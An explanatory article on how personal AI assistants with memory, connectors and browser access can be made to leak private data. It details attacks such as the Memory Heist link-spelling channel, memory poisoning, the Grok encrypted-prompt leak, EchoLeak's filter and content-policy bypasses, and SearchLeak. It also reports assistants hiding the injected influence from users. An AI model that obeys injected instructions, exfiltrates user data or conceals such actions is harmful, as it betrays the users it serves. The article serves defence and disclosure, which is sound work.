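# Personal AI assistants with system access: data theft risks and cybersecurity duties

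## How access turns a chatbot into a route to private data

A personal AI assistant is a chatbot that keeps information about its user and can act for that user through connected accounts, software or devices. At its centre is a large language model, a program that extends text one small piece (a *token*) at a time. Early chatbots did little more than answer questions. Their makers have since added stored notes about the user, links to mailboxes and bank accounts, web browsers and, in some products, control of the user's computer. An assistant with these powers usually runs as an *agent*, meaning that the model chooses an action, carries it out with a *tool* (a function it can call to fetch a web page, send an email or run code, for example) and reads the result before choosing the next action.

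By autumn 2026 such agents were ordinary consumer products. OpenAI announced its "dots" on 29 September. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* listed their jobs as scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements, budgeting and writing software. Anthropic previewed a rival, Claude Duet, three weeks later. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* reported that the agents from OpenAI and Meta were already popular by then.

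The security worry about these products is *exfiltration*, the unauthorised transfer of data to an outsider. Each new kind of access gives a thief more data to steal. Many kinds also add an *exfiltration channel*, any action or display feature that can carry data to an outsider.

### From answering questions to running a computer

A chatbot with no memory or tools has little private data to leak. It can draw only on its training and what the user has typed into the current conversation, and it can only write a reply. Even a reply can trigger a web request, though, because a chat window that displays pictures will fetch them from any web address the reply contains.

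*Memory* is information about the user that the assistant stores and loads into later conversations. It gives the assistant access to things the user mentioned months ago for some other purpose. The assistant can also write to this store, so text in today's conversation can affect one next month. Anthropic gave memory to paying Claude users in October 2025 and to free users in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026). *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) lists seven assistants with memory, six of which turn it on by default.

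A *connector* is a link that lets the assistant read or act in another service, such as a mailbox or a file store. The user typically signs in to that service once and approves a list of permissions. The service then issues an *access token*, a digital key that lets software act in the user's account without the password. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes ChatGPT reaching files, emails and documents through such permissions. A single connector can cover a wide range of data. The one on Anthropic's *Microsoft 365* page covers SharePoint and OneDrive files, Outlook mail and calendars, and Teams chats. Claude could at first only search these, but in July 2026 Anthropic added tools for sending email, changing calendar events and mailbox settings, and creating files. An organisation's administrators must enable these tools. Claude had gained access to health and fitness data in January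 for some American subscribers, and access to bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts followed in November.

Letting an assistant send email as well as search it adds more risk than it may seem. Search access already gives the assistant private data and lets strangers put text in front of it, since anyone can send an email to the mailbox. With permission to send, the assistant can also pass that data to outsiders through the same connector.

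With a browser, the assistant no longer needs a connector for each service. It can open any site where the user is logged in, read the pages, click, and fill in and submit forms, all of which looks to the site like the user's own activity. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* quotes OpenAI acknowledging that its ChatGPT agent "introduces new risks" by working directly with connector data and logged-in websites. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, became available to all paying subscribers in December 2025. By then it could run recurring tasks on a schedule and carry out an approved plan without asking again until the end.

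An assistant that controls a whole computer can also reach local files, installed programs and the command line. Claude gained this control in March 2026, in a research preview that lets it open files, run developer tools, and point and click on the screen. Engadget's *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer* reported that Claude should ask permission before such actions, but that Anthropic still recommended keeping sensitive information away from the feature. Security researchers now routinely study OpenClaw, another assistant with this kind of control. The problem with this level of access is that nobody lists what the assistant may touch. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes agents inheriting "ambient authority", meaning whatever credentials, network access and privileges exist where they run. An agent that reviews a stranger's code on a machine with cloud-storage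 keys can use those keys, even if the review doesn't require them.

### Why the model cannot tell whose instructions it is reading

A person can tell their own thoughts from someone else's speech because the two arrive by different routes, but a language model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens. That sequence includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, stored memories, the web page or email that a tool has just fetched, and the model's own earlier replies. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that the model has nothing else to go on apart from its trained weights.

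Developers try to restore the missing structure with role tags, which software inserts to show where each kind of text begins. The model should treat text under the user tag as a request, and text under the tool tag as outside data to use but never obey. They then train the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns.

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is *indirect* when the text is in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the victim is the person who asked for help with that content. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) recalls coining the term in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also depends on software mixing trusted and untrusted text. Microsoft (2025) notes that a plain text file is enough for an attack, that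 white letters on a white background can hide the instructions from the user, and that images, audio and video can also carry them.

Ye and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. They wrapped neutral passages from the web in each role tag in turn and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a given token. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on that activity. They then applied it to 200 real conversations per model, with the users' text moved under the tool tag. If tags governed the model's processing, the classifier should have scored that text as tool output. Instead, across four models, it scored the text as 76–88% "user" and never more than 20% "tool". Writing style affected the scores more than the tag did, and Ye and colleagues conclude that the models don't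 distinguish text that sounds like a role from text that has that role.

A second experiment linked this to data theft. An agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload the file. The researchers kept the command the same and varied the framing around it over 1,000 attempts. The agent uploaded the file 2% of the time when the classifier gave the command its lowest "user" scores, and 70% of the time when it gave the highest.

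This is good evidence for the mechanism in the models they examined, which had between 20 and 120 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence about the largest commercial assistants, because outsiders cannot probe their internals and can only observe their behaviour. Ye and colleagues cite work in which skilled human attackers beat leading models of late 2025 nearly every time, although the same models had almost perfect scores on fixed tests. They infer that the models had memorised known attacks and had not learned to recognise where text comes from. Models have improved since then. In a May 2026 paper they also cite, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 failed against automated attacks 11% and 25% of the time, respectively. It is doubtful that anyone can reduce such failure rates to zero, so many defences limit what a hijacked assistant can do.

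### The lethal trifecta

A model that follows instructions in a stranger's text is by itself a nuisance. An attacker can use it to steal data only when the same agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Willison gave this combination its usual name, the *lethal trifecta*.

1. An outsider emails Dana about a plant sale. Under the visible text is a line in white letters. It asks any assistant that processes the message to look up the gate code of Dana's allotment and attach it to the web address of a picture. The picture sits on a server that the outsider runs.
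2. Dana never notices the line, and that evening asks the assistant what has come in by email this week.
3. The assistant searches the mailbox. The plant-sale message comes back with the hidden line included and joins Dana's question in the same sequence of text.
4. The model treats the line as part of the request. It runs another search, finds the fictional code PLUM-42 in an old message, and writes its reply: an accurate summary of the week's mail, followed by a picture whose address ends in PLUM-42.
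5. Dana's app requests the picture in order to display it. The request necessarily contains the full address. The outsider's server returns a blank image and records the address in its log, where the outsider reads the code.

Dana didn't click on anything. Security researchers call this a *zero-click attack*, which needs no mistake or special action by the victim beyond normal use of the product. The best-known real example is EchoLeak, which used an unread email to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

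The theft fails if any one element is missing. Willison listed 17 products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of attack between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by removing the last element, the channel that carried the data out, which left the model just as likely to follow the hidden instruction.

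OpenAI needed more than one attempt to close the picture channel. In December 2023 it introduced a check on whether an image was safe to load. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, welcomed the check but found it "a bit weird", since it did not simply block images from other sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why an *allow-list*, a list of the only addresses, recipients or actions that a system permits, falls short even if it names only reputable sites. Many of those sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted address and end at the attacker's. Under OpenAI's current, stricter rule, the assistant may automatically load only an exact address that a separate web crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found in public. An address ending in Dana's gate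 code would fail that test, so the assistant would have to try another site or show the user a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the user may see the information before it is sent.

Besides pictures, Microsoft's list of channels for leaking data includes links that the user might click, tools that can write to a public place, and covert signals, in which an observer learns one bit of information from whether the assistant called a tool. Schneier's *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* (September 2025) describes an attack on the note-taking service Notion, in which hidden text in a PDF led the agent to collect client data and send it out through its own web-search tool. It is easy to forget that every search query sends information out as well as bringing it in.

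### Four routes of attack

Dana's outsider used injected content, the only one of four routes to the data that is specific to language models. The trifecta does not describe all of the other three.

A thief with a copy of an access token can bypass the model and open the mailbox directly, without using a hidden line of text or a picture. The service is unlikely to block the access because the token is genuine. Assistants increase this danger by gathering many tokens in one place and handling them as they work. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists prompts, logs and tool output as places where keys and tokens can be exposed.

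Many assistants accept tools from other developers and *skills*, which are packages of instructions and code that give the assistant a new ability. A user may install a malicious add-on for some useful purpose, and it then runs with the assistant's privileges. In April 2025, Microsoft (2025) warned developers that a tool can change after the user has approved it and then begin to take data, so inspecting it only at installation is not enough. In August 2026, Anthropic began offering business customers automatic scans of third-party skills whenever someone uploads or edits one.

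Exposed or faulty software is the oldest route. An assistant is also a program with servers, files and login pages, so it has the usual bugs of such programs. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists well-known web flaws among the causes of private data leaks, such as one that lets an outsider request files outside the folder a program should serve. An owner can also leave a sound program open to the internet by mistake. A publicly known flaw normally receives a *CVE number*, which vendors and users can use to refer to it. Vendors can permanently fix a faulty file server with a patch, but no one has yet found a patch that stops attackers from persuading a language model to leak data.

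### What personalisation adds

A company's customer-service bot can leak data by any of these routes, but a personal assistant is a better target, in part because it holds a ready-made profile of its user. An attacker who breaks into an ordinary email account has to read years of messages to learn who the owner is, whereas an assistant has already collected that information. To measure how much assistants keep, Jarin and colleagues held about 3,800 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They posed as two invented people with details so unusual that the assistants could only have drawn them from the account's memory. The assistants stored demographic, family and health information, among much else. On average, the memory that users could inspect showed about 20% fewer attributes than the assistants had kept. Two invented people are a small sample,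 and at least one of the products has since changed. In August, Anthropic began keeping topics such as health and beliefs out of Claude's memory unless the user opts in.

Permissions also outlast the task they were granted for. When someone connects a mailbox to find one invoice, it usually stays connected, and any later conversation can draw on it. Since July 2026 Claude has been able to run scheduled tasks while all the user's devices are offline, so an injected instruction may take effect when nobody is there to notice it. Permissions also carry more risk when the assistant keeps a profile of the user. When Jarin and colleagues tested whether Gemini would disclose what it remembered to an outside email recipient, they measured a leakage rate of 31.9%.

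Memory that lasts between sessions also lets an attack continue after the session in which it began. In *memory poisoning*, an outsider plants false facts or instructions in the assistant's memory to affect later conversations. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) lists such entries among the main risks of agents because they persist across sessions. They can remain even after the user deletes the email that carried them. Planting them may not take much skill. When Jarin and colleagues pasted in documents that happened to contain phrases such as "remember", as many innocent notes and forwarded emails do, Copilot stored 25% more personal attributes than without such phrases, and Claude stored 15% more. Clearing the memory afterwards helped a good deal, but all five assistants still disclosed some details that the researchers had deleted.

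## Claude's memory: leaking and corrupting what an assistant remembers

In *The Memory Heist* (2026), developer Ayush Paul showed on 9 July how Claude's everyday chat app could leak private data. The attack used only what Claude remembered about Paul and its tool for reading web pages, without a connected mailbox or any experimental features.

### The Memory Heist

Claude's memory had two parts. Once a day, the system condensed recent conversations into a few paragraphs about the user, which it loaded into every new conversation. Claude could also search the user's full chat history when it needed more detail. Paul considered the memory store itself secure and looked instead for a way to extract its contents through the web.

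The web tool, *web_fetch*, returns the contents of a page at a given address. Paul set up a server that logged every request, then asked Claude to visit an address on it that ended in Paul's real name, but the request failed. Paul worked out that the tool accepts an address only if the user typed it, a web search returned it, or a page Claude had already fetched linked to it, so Claude could not compose its own. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, points out that this rule is deterministic. Ordinary software enforces it, so an injected command to add private data to an address fails however persuasive it is.

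The exception for links on fetched pages was meant to let Claude click through a website. But a website's owner decides what it links to. Paul built a site whose front page had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen. Each led to a page with 27 more links, which added a second character to the address, and so on without end. When Paul asked Claude to spell out "ayush-paul" by following links, the server logged ten requests, each one character longer than the last. The tool allowed all ten because Claude had just seen each address as a link.

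Paul still had to make Claude do this without being asked by the user. Simple injected commands were unreliable, and a fake loyalty scheme made Claude suspicious. Paul succeeded with a page that imitated a security check from Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites from automated traffic. The page presented the spelling exercise as the way for an AI assistant to identify its user before entering a coffee shop's site. Paul's server showed the page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a cautious user who opened the link in a browser would not have seen it.

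In *The Read-Only Lie*, a post on a personal blog, dyb reports that Claude leaked the full name, employer and home town of a user, Paul, and finished its reply without any sign of the leak. Paul had never told Claude his home town. dyb says Claude inferred it from the name of a high-school hackathon. Theft from an assistant's memory can therefore include facts that are not stored there but that the assistant can infer.

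Paul tested one account and gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would have worked on other people. Tencent's *Why AI Agent's Memory Becomes Attacker's Data Goldmine* (2026) describes how the company's security laboratory reproduced the attack. The researchers put an API key, which is a password for software, in the memory of their own test agent and added digits to the menu of links. Their server's log then contained the whole key. They had given the agent standing instructions to follow any directions it found on web pages, so the result doesn't show how commercial assistants behave. It does show that the method can extract a random string as well as a familiar name. The agent also told its user that the supposed coffee shop looked more like a verification system, which an attentive person might have found odd.

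### Why a tool that only reads can send data

Developers call a tool "read-only" when it cannot change anything on the server it visits. The web_fetch tool fits that description because it can only request pages. But each request tells the server which page the assistant chose, and someone who controls the site can arrange its links so that this choice answers a question.

One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a page offers *k* links and the server records which one the assistant follows, the choice reveals at most log₂(*k*) bits, because that many yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one item among *k*. This is 4.70 bits per fetch with 26 letters and 4.75 with Paul's 27 characters. A series of *n* fetches can take *kⁿ* different paths, so it carries at most *n* × log₂(*k*) bits. Ten fetches with 27 links each can carry 47.5 bits, which is enough to distinguish about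 206 trillion strings and spell any ten-character name.

These figures are upper bounds because names are predictable, and once a server has received "ayus", the "h" adds little information. dyb estimates that the name, employer and town together took about 30 characters, or 143 bits (18 bytes). Tencent's agent took one to two seconds per link, so at that speed the whole theft would take 30 to 60 seconds.

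Anthropic's rule made theft slower and easier to spot but did not stop it. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, developer documentation from before Paul's post, sets a maximum address length of 250 characters. If Claude had been free to compose addresses, one request could have carried a couple of hundred characters of private data. The rule cut that to one character per request on a site like Paul's.

Capping the number of fetches would have helped more. The documentation described an optional cap, which was off by default. Its sample code allows five fetches. Paul's site would have used one to load the front page and four to collect letters, for 19 bits in all. An attacker can partly make up for a cap by putting more links on each page, but doubling the bits per fetch means squaring the number of links, from 27 to 729. Even a page with only two links leaks one bit each time the assistant picks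 one.

Computer scientists call such a path a *covert channel*, meaning a route that carries information though nobody designed it to. dyb traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Butler Lampson. dyb also lists other things an outsider might observe about an agent, including the timing, order and number of its requests, so closing one route leaves others open.

### Anthropic's response

The weak point was public long before the attack. When Anthropic released the tool in September 2025, Willison (2025) had hoped that it would accept only addresses from the user's prompts, and was disappointed to find that it also accepted links from earlier results. Anthropic warned of "residual risk" in its documentation and advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. Claude's own chat app met neither condition, since it combined the tool with the open web and Claude's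 memory of the user.

Paul reported the attack to Anthropic through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports for companies. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. It then removed web_fetch's ability to follow links from the pages it had fetched. This blocks Paul's attack in the chat app whether or not Claude recognises the next fake security check. But it also stops Claude from clicking through a site in this way, so a user who wants a page three links deep has to supply its address or hope that a search finds it.

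For developers who build their own assistants on Claude, the web fetch tool still allows links from fetched pages by default, though a new setting excludes them, according to Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the developer documentation as it stood in November 2026. The documentation also describes a check that refuses addresses that appear to contain a password or key the user did not supply. This check might have interrupted the theft of Tencent's API key, but it does not cover personal details such as a name or home town. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show that Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs agents for developers, did not get the basic rule on addresses until 7 October, and that its version also accepts links from fetched pages. Since 20 October, administrators have been able to turn web_fetch off for their whole organisation.

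The repair left other routes to the same memory open. SecurityBuzz's *Researchers Say Claude Flaws Could Be Chained to Silently Exfiltrate User Data* describes "Claudy Day", in which the security company Oasis combined a hidden prompt, a misleading redirect and one of Anthropic's own interfaces to reach a user's chat history and stored memory. dyb counts six attacks on Claude products between October 2025 and July 2026, each of which used a different channel to get data out and received its own patch. dyb expects the number of possible channels to grow faster than the patches, because every new tool can combine with all the existing ones. dyb argues this rather than measuring it, but the six cases are consistent with it.

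### Planting false memories

An outsider who can influence an assistant may also want to plant something in its memory. In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that untrusted content could make ChatGPT store an instruction as a memory. In every new conversation, ChatGPT's Mac app then sent the user's messages and its own replies to Rehberger's server by putting them in image addresses. OpenAI blocked this way of sending data from the app, but untrusted content could still create memories. *Windsurf*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a similar attack on a code editor with a built-in assistant, in which the image can be a single transparent pixel.

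Claude's memory tool now comes with standing instructions never to store a command word for word, such as one to visit a certain site with every message. Rehberger suspected that Anthropic had added this rule because of the earlier attacks, and in 2026 tried planting false facts instead of commands. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes the test. Rehberger asked ChatGPT to draw a puzzle whose solution was a statement about the user, with some of the text in dark letters on a dark background. Rehberger then gave the picture to Claude Opus 4.7 in a new account and asked only for an analysis.

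In the run that Rehberger shows in detail, Claude solved the puzzle, checked its memory and added four entries recording that the user was called Neo, was 43, worked as an astronaut at NASA, and liked ice cream and cookies. Claude stored false information in 5 of 10 runs, although in all 10 it either noted a possible prompt injection or questioned whether it should save such things. A model that recognises an attack may therefore still fail to resist it, and a vendor that measured only whether Claude noticed would have missed these failures.

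Ten runs are too few for a precise rate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The planted facts were harmless, and Rehberger found Opus 4.7 harder to attack than earlier models. Rehberger had reported the technique to Anthropic in March 2026. Anthropic classified the report as a safety issue, closed it, and suggested another address, but Rehberger never received an answer from there.

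*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) set a stricter test. The study covered agents that process a user's email, sometimes on a schedule with nobody watching, and gave the attacker one email and no feedback. An attack counted as a success only if the agent stored the false memory, said nothing to the user that revealed it, and later behaved differently because of it. For example, an email could convince Dana's agent that Dana wants a certain "accountant" to receive a copy of every invoice. The theft begins weeks later, when Dana asks the agent to send an invoice and it also sends the "accountant" a copy, following what looks like Dana's own preference.

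The researchers built 108 cases, some with false facts and others with false preferences. Each case placed one hostile message among ordinary ones on a working mail server, then ended with a question in a new session to test whether the false memory had taken effect. To write the hostile messages, the researchers trained a language model against a stand-in agent on their own computers. They scored each draft on whether the stand-in stored the memory and whether its reply gave the attack away. They trained the model on the best drafts, then used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring messages more likely. The trained model needed no contact with the victim's agent before sending its one email.

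In 56 test cases kept out of training, the attack succeeded 49 times (87.5%) against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and 40 times (71.4%) against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software kit and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two set-ups differ in both model and surrounding software, so the gap does not show that Claude Sonnet is the safer model. Zhang and colleagues tried six models in all, and their attack was more reliable than any of seven existing methods. It also worked on two other agents and a different kind of memory store, and it remained effective against defences that filter the input, strengthen the model or restrict the system around it.

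These rates are far more worrying than Rehberger's five in ten, because in each success the attack stayed hidden and had a later effect. However, the researchers assume that users do not see the agent's individual tool calls and do not routinely read its memory. Both assumptions are realistic for OpenClaw, which keeps its memory in text files that most users have little reason to open. The attack would be much harder to hide in a product that asked for approval before every write.

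False memories can also do damage without sending any data out. Cisco warns that an attacker who compromised the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could lead it to write passwords and other secrets directly into a company's finished software.

### The Grok leak

A poisoned memory is dangerous because the assistant treats an outsider's text as its own record. A flaw in Grok, xAI's assistant, involved a similar confusion within a single conversation. *Grok chat history leak*, published by the security company Adversa AI on 20 August 2026, describes web pages that contain encrypted instructions. A filter that scans the page finds only meaningless characters. When a user asks for a summary, Grok decrypts the text with its own code-running tool and trusts the result as it would its own work. It then sends the user's data to the attacker's server.

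The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (2026) lists the leaked data as the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and the history of the active chat. Adversa AI succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts. That rate is only approximate because there were so few attempts, but an attacker who can show a page to thousands of users does not need a high success rate.

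Adversa AI told xAI about the problem on 3 June 2026 and could still reproduce the theft on 19 August. xAI had not issued a patch or a public warning by then. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that the same method could also bypass safety rules in Google's Gemini, though Adversa AI's success rate there had fallen sharply since June.

### Comparing the remedies

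Restricting links is the most dependable available remedy against theft because it works even if the attacker has fooled the model. It does nothing about false memories, which enter through content that the user has asked the assistant to read. dyb suggests two measures that are less strict than an allow-list. The first lets the assistant follow links only on sites that the user has named in that conversation. This would keep most ordinary browsing, but someone who asked Claude to visit Paul's coffee shop would have approved the attacker's site. The second is an alarm for rapid requests to one site with addresses that grow by a single character. It would have caught Paul before he had the full name, but an attacker who knew about the alarm could choose a different pattern, so it works better as a supplement than as the main defence.

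Showing users each memory write addresses poisoning directly, but a notice is easy to miss. Windsurf displayed one in a corner of the screen, and even Rehberger, who was looking for this kind of attack, several times didn't notice right away that the editor had saved something during normal work. A notice helps even less when an agent reads email overnight. Requiring approval before the write takes effect is a stronger protection, but it interrupts users often, and people who have approved twenty harmless entries may not read the next one. A sensible compromise would be to ask for approval only when the new memory comes from something other than the user's own words.

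That requires the system to record where each memory came from. Adversa AI recommends labeling any text that an assistant fetches or decrypts with its source, and checking tool calls that use the text. A label would mark "works as an astronaut at NASA" as a claim from a picture that the user uploaded. If the picture later proved hostile, the user could remove everything that came from it. The label has to survive Claude's daily summary, which merges many conversations into a few paragraphs. Software outside the model also has to enforce the label, since experiments on role tags by Ye and colleagues suggest that a model may ignore a label it only reads. Banning all memories from outside content would be simpler, but then an assistant could not remember a flight time from a booking email.

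Labels would have done little for Paul, because the stolen facts were true and came from Paul's own conversations. Deletion helps in such cases, since an attacker can't steal what the assistant no longer holds, but it has to be thorough and happen before the attack. Removing the entry for a home town is not enough if Claude can work out the town from a hackathon. Claude also looks in old chats as well as the daily summary, so users who want a fact gone need to delete the chats that mention it too. Even then, some of it may remain, as Jarin and colleagues found.

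## Microsoft 365 Copilot: stealing data with an unread email

Clearing an assistant's memory does little to protect data if the assistant can still search the original emails, as Microsoft 365 Copilot can. Microsoft sells it to businesses for use inside Outlook, Teams and its other office programs, and offers consumers a separate version, Copilot Personal. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly found ways to steal data through the business product, and Microsoft has fixed one flaw after another. This makes it a good case for examining whether fixing flaws individually makes an assistant safer.

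### What Copilot can read

Copilot has the same permissions as the employee using it, so only employees who can open the payroll folder can ask it about salaries. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists the data it can reach: emails, meeting invitations and notes, SharePoint documents, OneDrive files and anything else the company has indexed. These permissions keep employees out of one another's files, but they don't help when an outsider controls what Copilot does, because the outsider then has the employee's access without logging in.

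Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, that Copilot uses *retrieval-augmented generation*. The system searches the company's data, which the model did not learn in training, for passages that seem relevant to a question and inserts them into the text the model reads before answering. That data includes the mailbox, so when an employee asks a question that brings up a stranger's message, the message can end up beside confidential documents in the same prompt, even if the employee has never opened it.

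An early attack on Copilot still required the user to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a phishing email, from February 2024, that led Copilot to search the inbox for sensitive information and hide it in a link in its reply, using invisible characters. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found an attack that required no click from the user. It had the attack working in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack from public material. They did not run it, and Microsoft's filters are proprietary, so parts of their explanation are inference.

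The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like routine business. The attack starts only when the employee asks Copilot a question, for example about a project, and the search retrieves the email along with the project's files. The email contains instructions for Copilot to put the most sensitive details available to it into a web address in its reply. To work, the attack had to get past three defences.

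One defense was the *XPIA classifier*, which scans incoming text for signs of indirect prompt injection. XPIA stands for "cross-prompt injection attempt", Microsoft's term for this kind of attack. The classifier would have flagged an email that told Copilot to ignore its previous instructions, but Aim Labs worded its email as a request to the human recipient, and the classifier let it through. A filter that looks only at the text will struggle with such an email, because requests to gather project files are ordinary in an office. This one was dangerous only because an assistant with access to the files might act on it for a stranger. The email also asked that the answer not mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's reply gave the employee no hint that an outside message had influenced it.

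Another defence removed links to outside sites from Copilot's replies. Copilot formats its replies in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures. In Markdown, the address can come straight after the link's text, or the text can carry a label, with the address listed elsewhere under the same label. Both forms look the same on screen, but Microsoft's filter caught only the first, so Aim Labs used the second. A link alone would still have required the employee to click, as in 2024.

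The attack avoided the need for a click by using an image, which the app fetches as soon as it displays the reply. Copilot's website sends the browser a *content security policy*, which lists the domains from which a page may load images and other content. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service for previewing web content was, and that service would fetch any address it received. Aim Labs therefore had Copilot write an image address that pointed to Teams and contained the attacker's address. When the browser contacted Teams, Teams contacted the attacker's server, which received the stolen details as part of the address, while the employee saw at most a broken image.

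Microsoft had started fixing the flaw by April 2025 and finished in May. It made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs described the attack, and knew of no case in which the flaw had been exploited. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes labelled links and embedded pictures from outside content. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to exclude external messages from some of Copilot's work.

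The flaw is numbered CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Both agreed that an attacker needed no account and no action by the user. The gap between their scores is a reason not to read much into small differences on this scale.

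Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft in a production system. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison's description seems more accurate, since the 2024 attack had also taken mailbox data from the same assistant. EchoLeak added a way to steal the data without a click, by chaining three bypasses that each looked minor.

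Reddy and Gujral also rate eight defences against each step of the attack. They expect tags around outside text, and rules that favour internal sources, to fail against the final zero-click theft. They expect tight control over web requests to stop it, and expect the same of human approval for anything that involves external content. These ratings are reasoned opinions. One sentence in the paper attributes them to "our tests", but Reddy and Gujral state elsewhere that they ran no experiments. Control over web requests can also easily fail. In EchoLeak, Copilot already had a list of permitted domains, and the data left through one of them.

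### Reprompt and SearchLeak

Researchers at Varonis, another security company, put instructions into a link to Copilot itself instead of sending an email for Copilot to find. Many search pages accept a query as part of their web address, so a link can open the page with the search already filled in. On Copilot's pages, the model treated the query text as a prompt and acted on it as soon as the page opened.

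Reprompt used this against Copilot Personal, the consumer product. The victim clicked once on a genuine Microsoft link. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt*, a republished article by Varonis, the link contained only an opening prompt, and all later commands came from the attacker's server. The attacker could ask Copilot where the victim lived or what holidays they had planned. Neither inspecting the link nor running security software on the victim's computer would have revealed what the attacker was after. The attack needed no plugins or connectors. Varonis reported it to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026.

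SearchLeak applied the technique to the business product. Taler, the Varonis researcher who found both attacks, was surprised that it still worked against Copilot's Enterprise Search, which is supposed to have extra safeguards. SearchLeak combined three weaknesses, none of which would have been enough alone.

- **The link.** Enterprise Search treated the query in the web address as instructions. Without this, an outsider could not have told Copilot to search the mailbox and put what it found into the address of a picture.
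- **The timing.** Microsoft neutralised pictures and other active content only after Copilot had finished its reply. Without this delay, the browser would have shown the picture's code as harmless text.
- **Bing.** The content security policy allowed images from Microsoft's search engine, which has a feature that fetches a picture from any address in order to analyse it. Without this, the browser would have refused to contact the attacker's server.

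The delay mattered because Copilot, like most chatbots, displays its reply while still writing it. When the code for a picture arrives, the browser requests the picture immediately, without waiting for the rest of the reply or the safety check. Once Copilot finishes, the safeguard wraps the reply in a block that makes the browser show code as plain text. The picture disappears from the screen, but the browser has already sent the request, with the stolen data in its address. Programmers call this a *race condition*, a fault whose outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

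Cleaning a reply after the browser displays it works for content that matters only when a person reads it, such as an insult the user has not yet noticed, but it can't undo a web request. Taler therefore recommends cleaning each part of the reply before the browser displays it. Because a picture's code may arrive in fragments that look harmless separately, the filter has to hold back an unfinished piece until enough has arrived to identify it, which causes a slight delay.

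Taler's demonstration extracted only the subject line of one email, but many services put login codes in subject lines, and these codes often remain valid for several minutes. An attacker with such a code might get into an account unrelated to Microsoft. Ordinary phishing protections would have been of little use because the link led to a Microsoft domain.

The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reported that Microsoft assigned SearchLeak the number CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical on its own scale, although the CVSS score was only 6.5, or medium. The score is lower because the victim has to click. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42827* (2026), an entry in the security company's catalogue, gives 7.5 for a Copilot data leak from the previous month that needed no click. Requiring a single click on a trustworthy-looking link does little to protect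 people, so Microsoft's rating probably conveys the danger better. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers and found no evidence of malicious use.

### Copilot Cowork, ChatMate and CoSnitch

Three other disclosures in 2026 involved newer abilities. In May, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) described a leak in Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks for business users. Cowork could email the user without asking for approval. Although the user was the only recipient, the emails could contain pictures from outside websites. When the user opened a message, the mail program requested the pictures and sent data out with the request.

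Willison adds that OneDrive can create download links that work without a login. An injected instruction could have made Copilot leak such a link, letting the attacker download the file. Address limits that slow down theft, as in the attack on Claude's memory, give much less protection here. Copying out a long report one character at a time would take thousands of requests, but the attacker could get the whole report by copying out only a short link.

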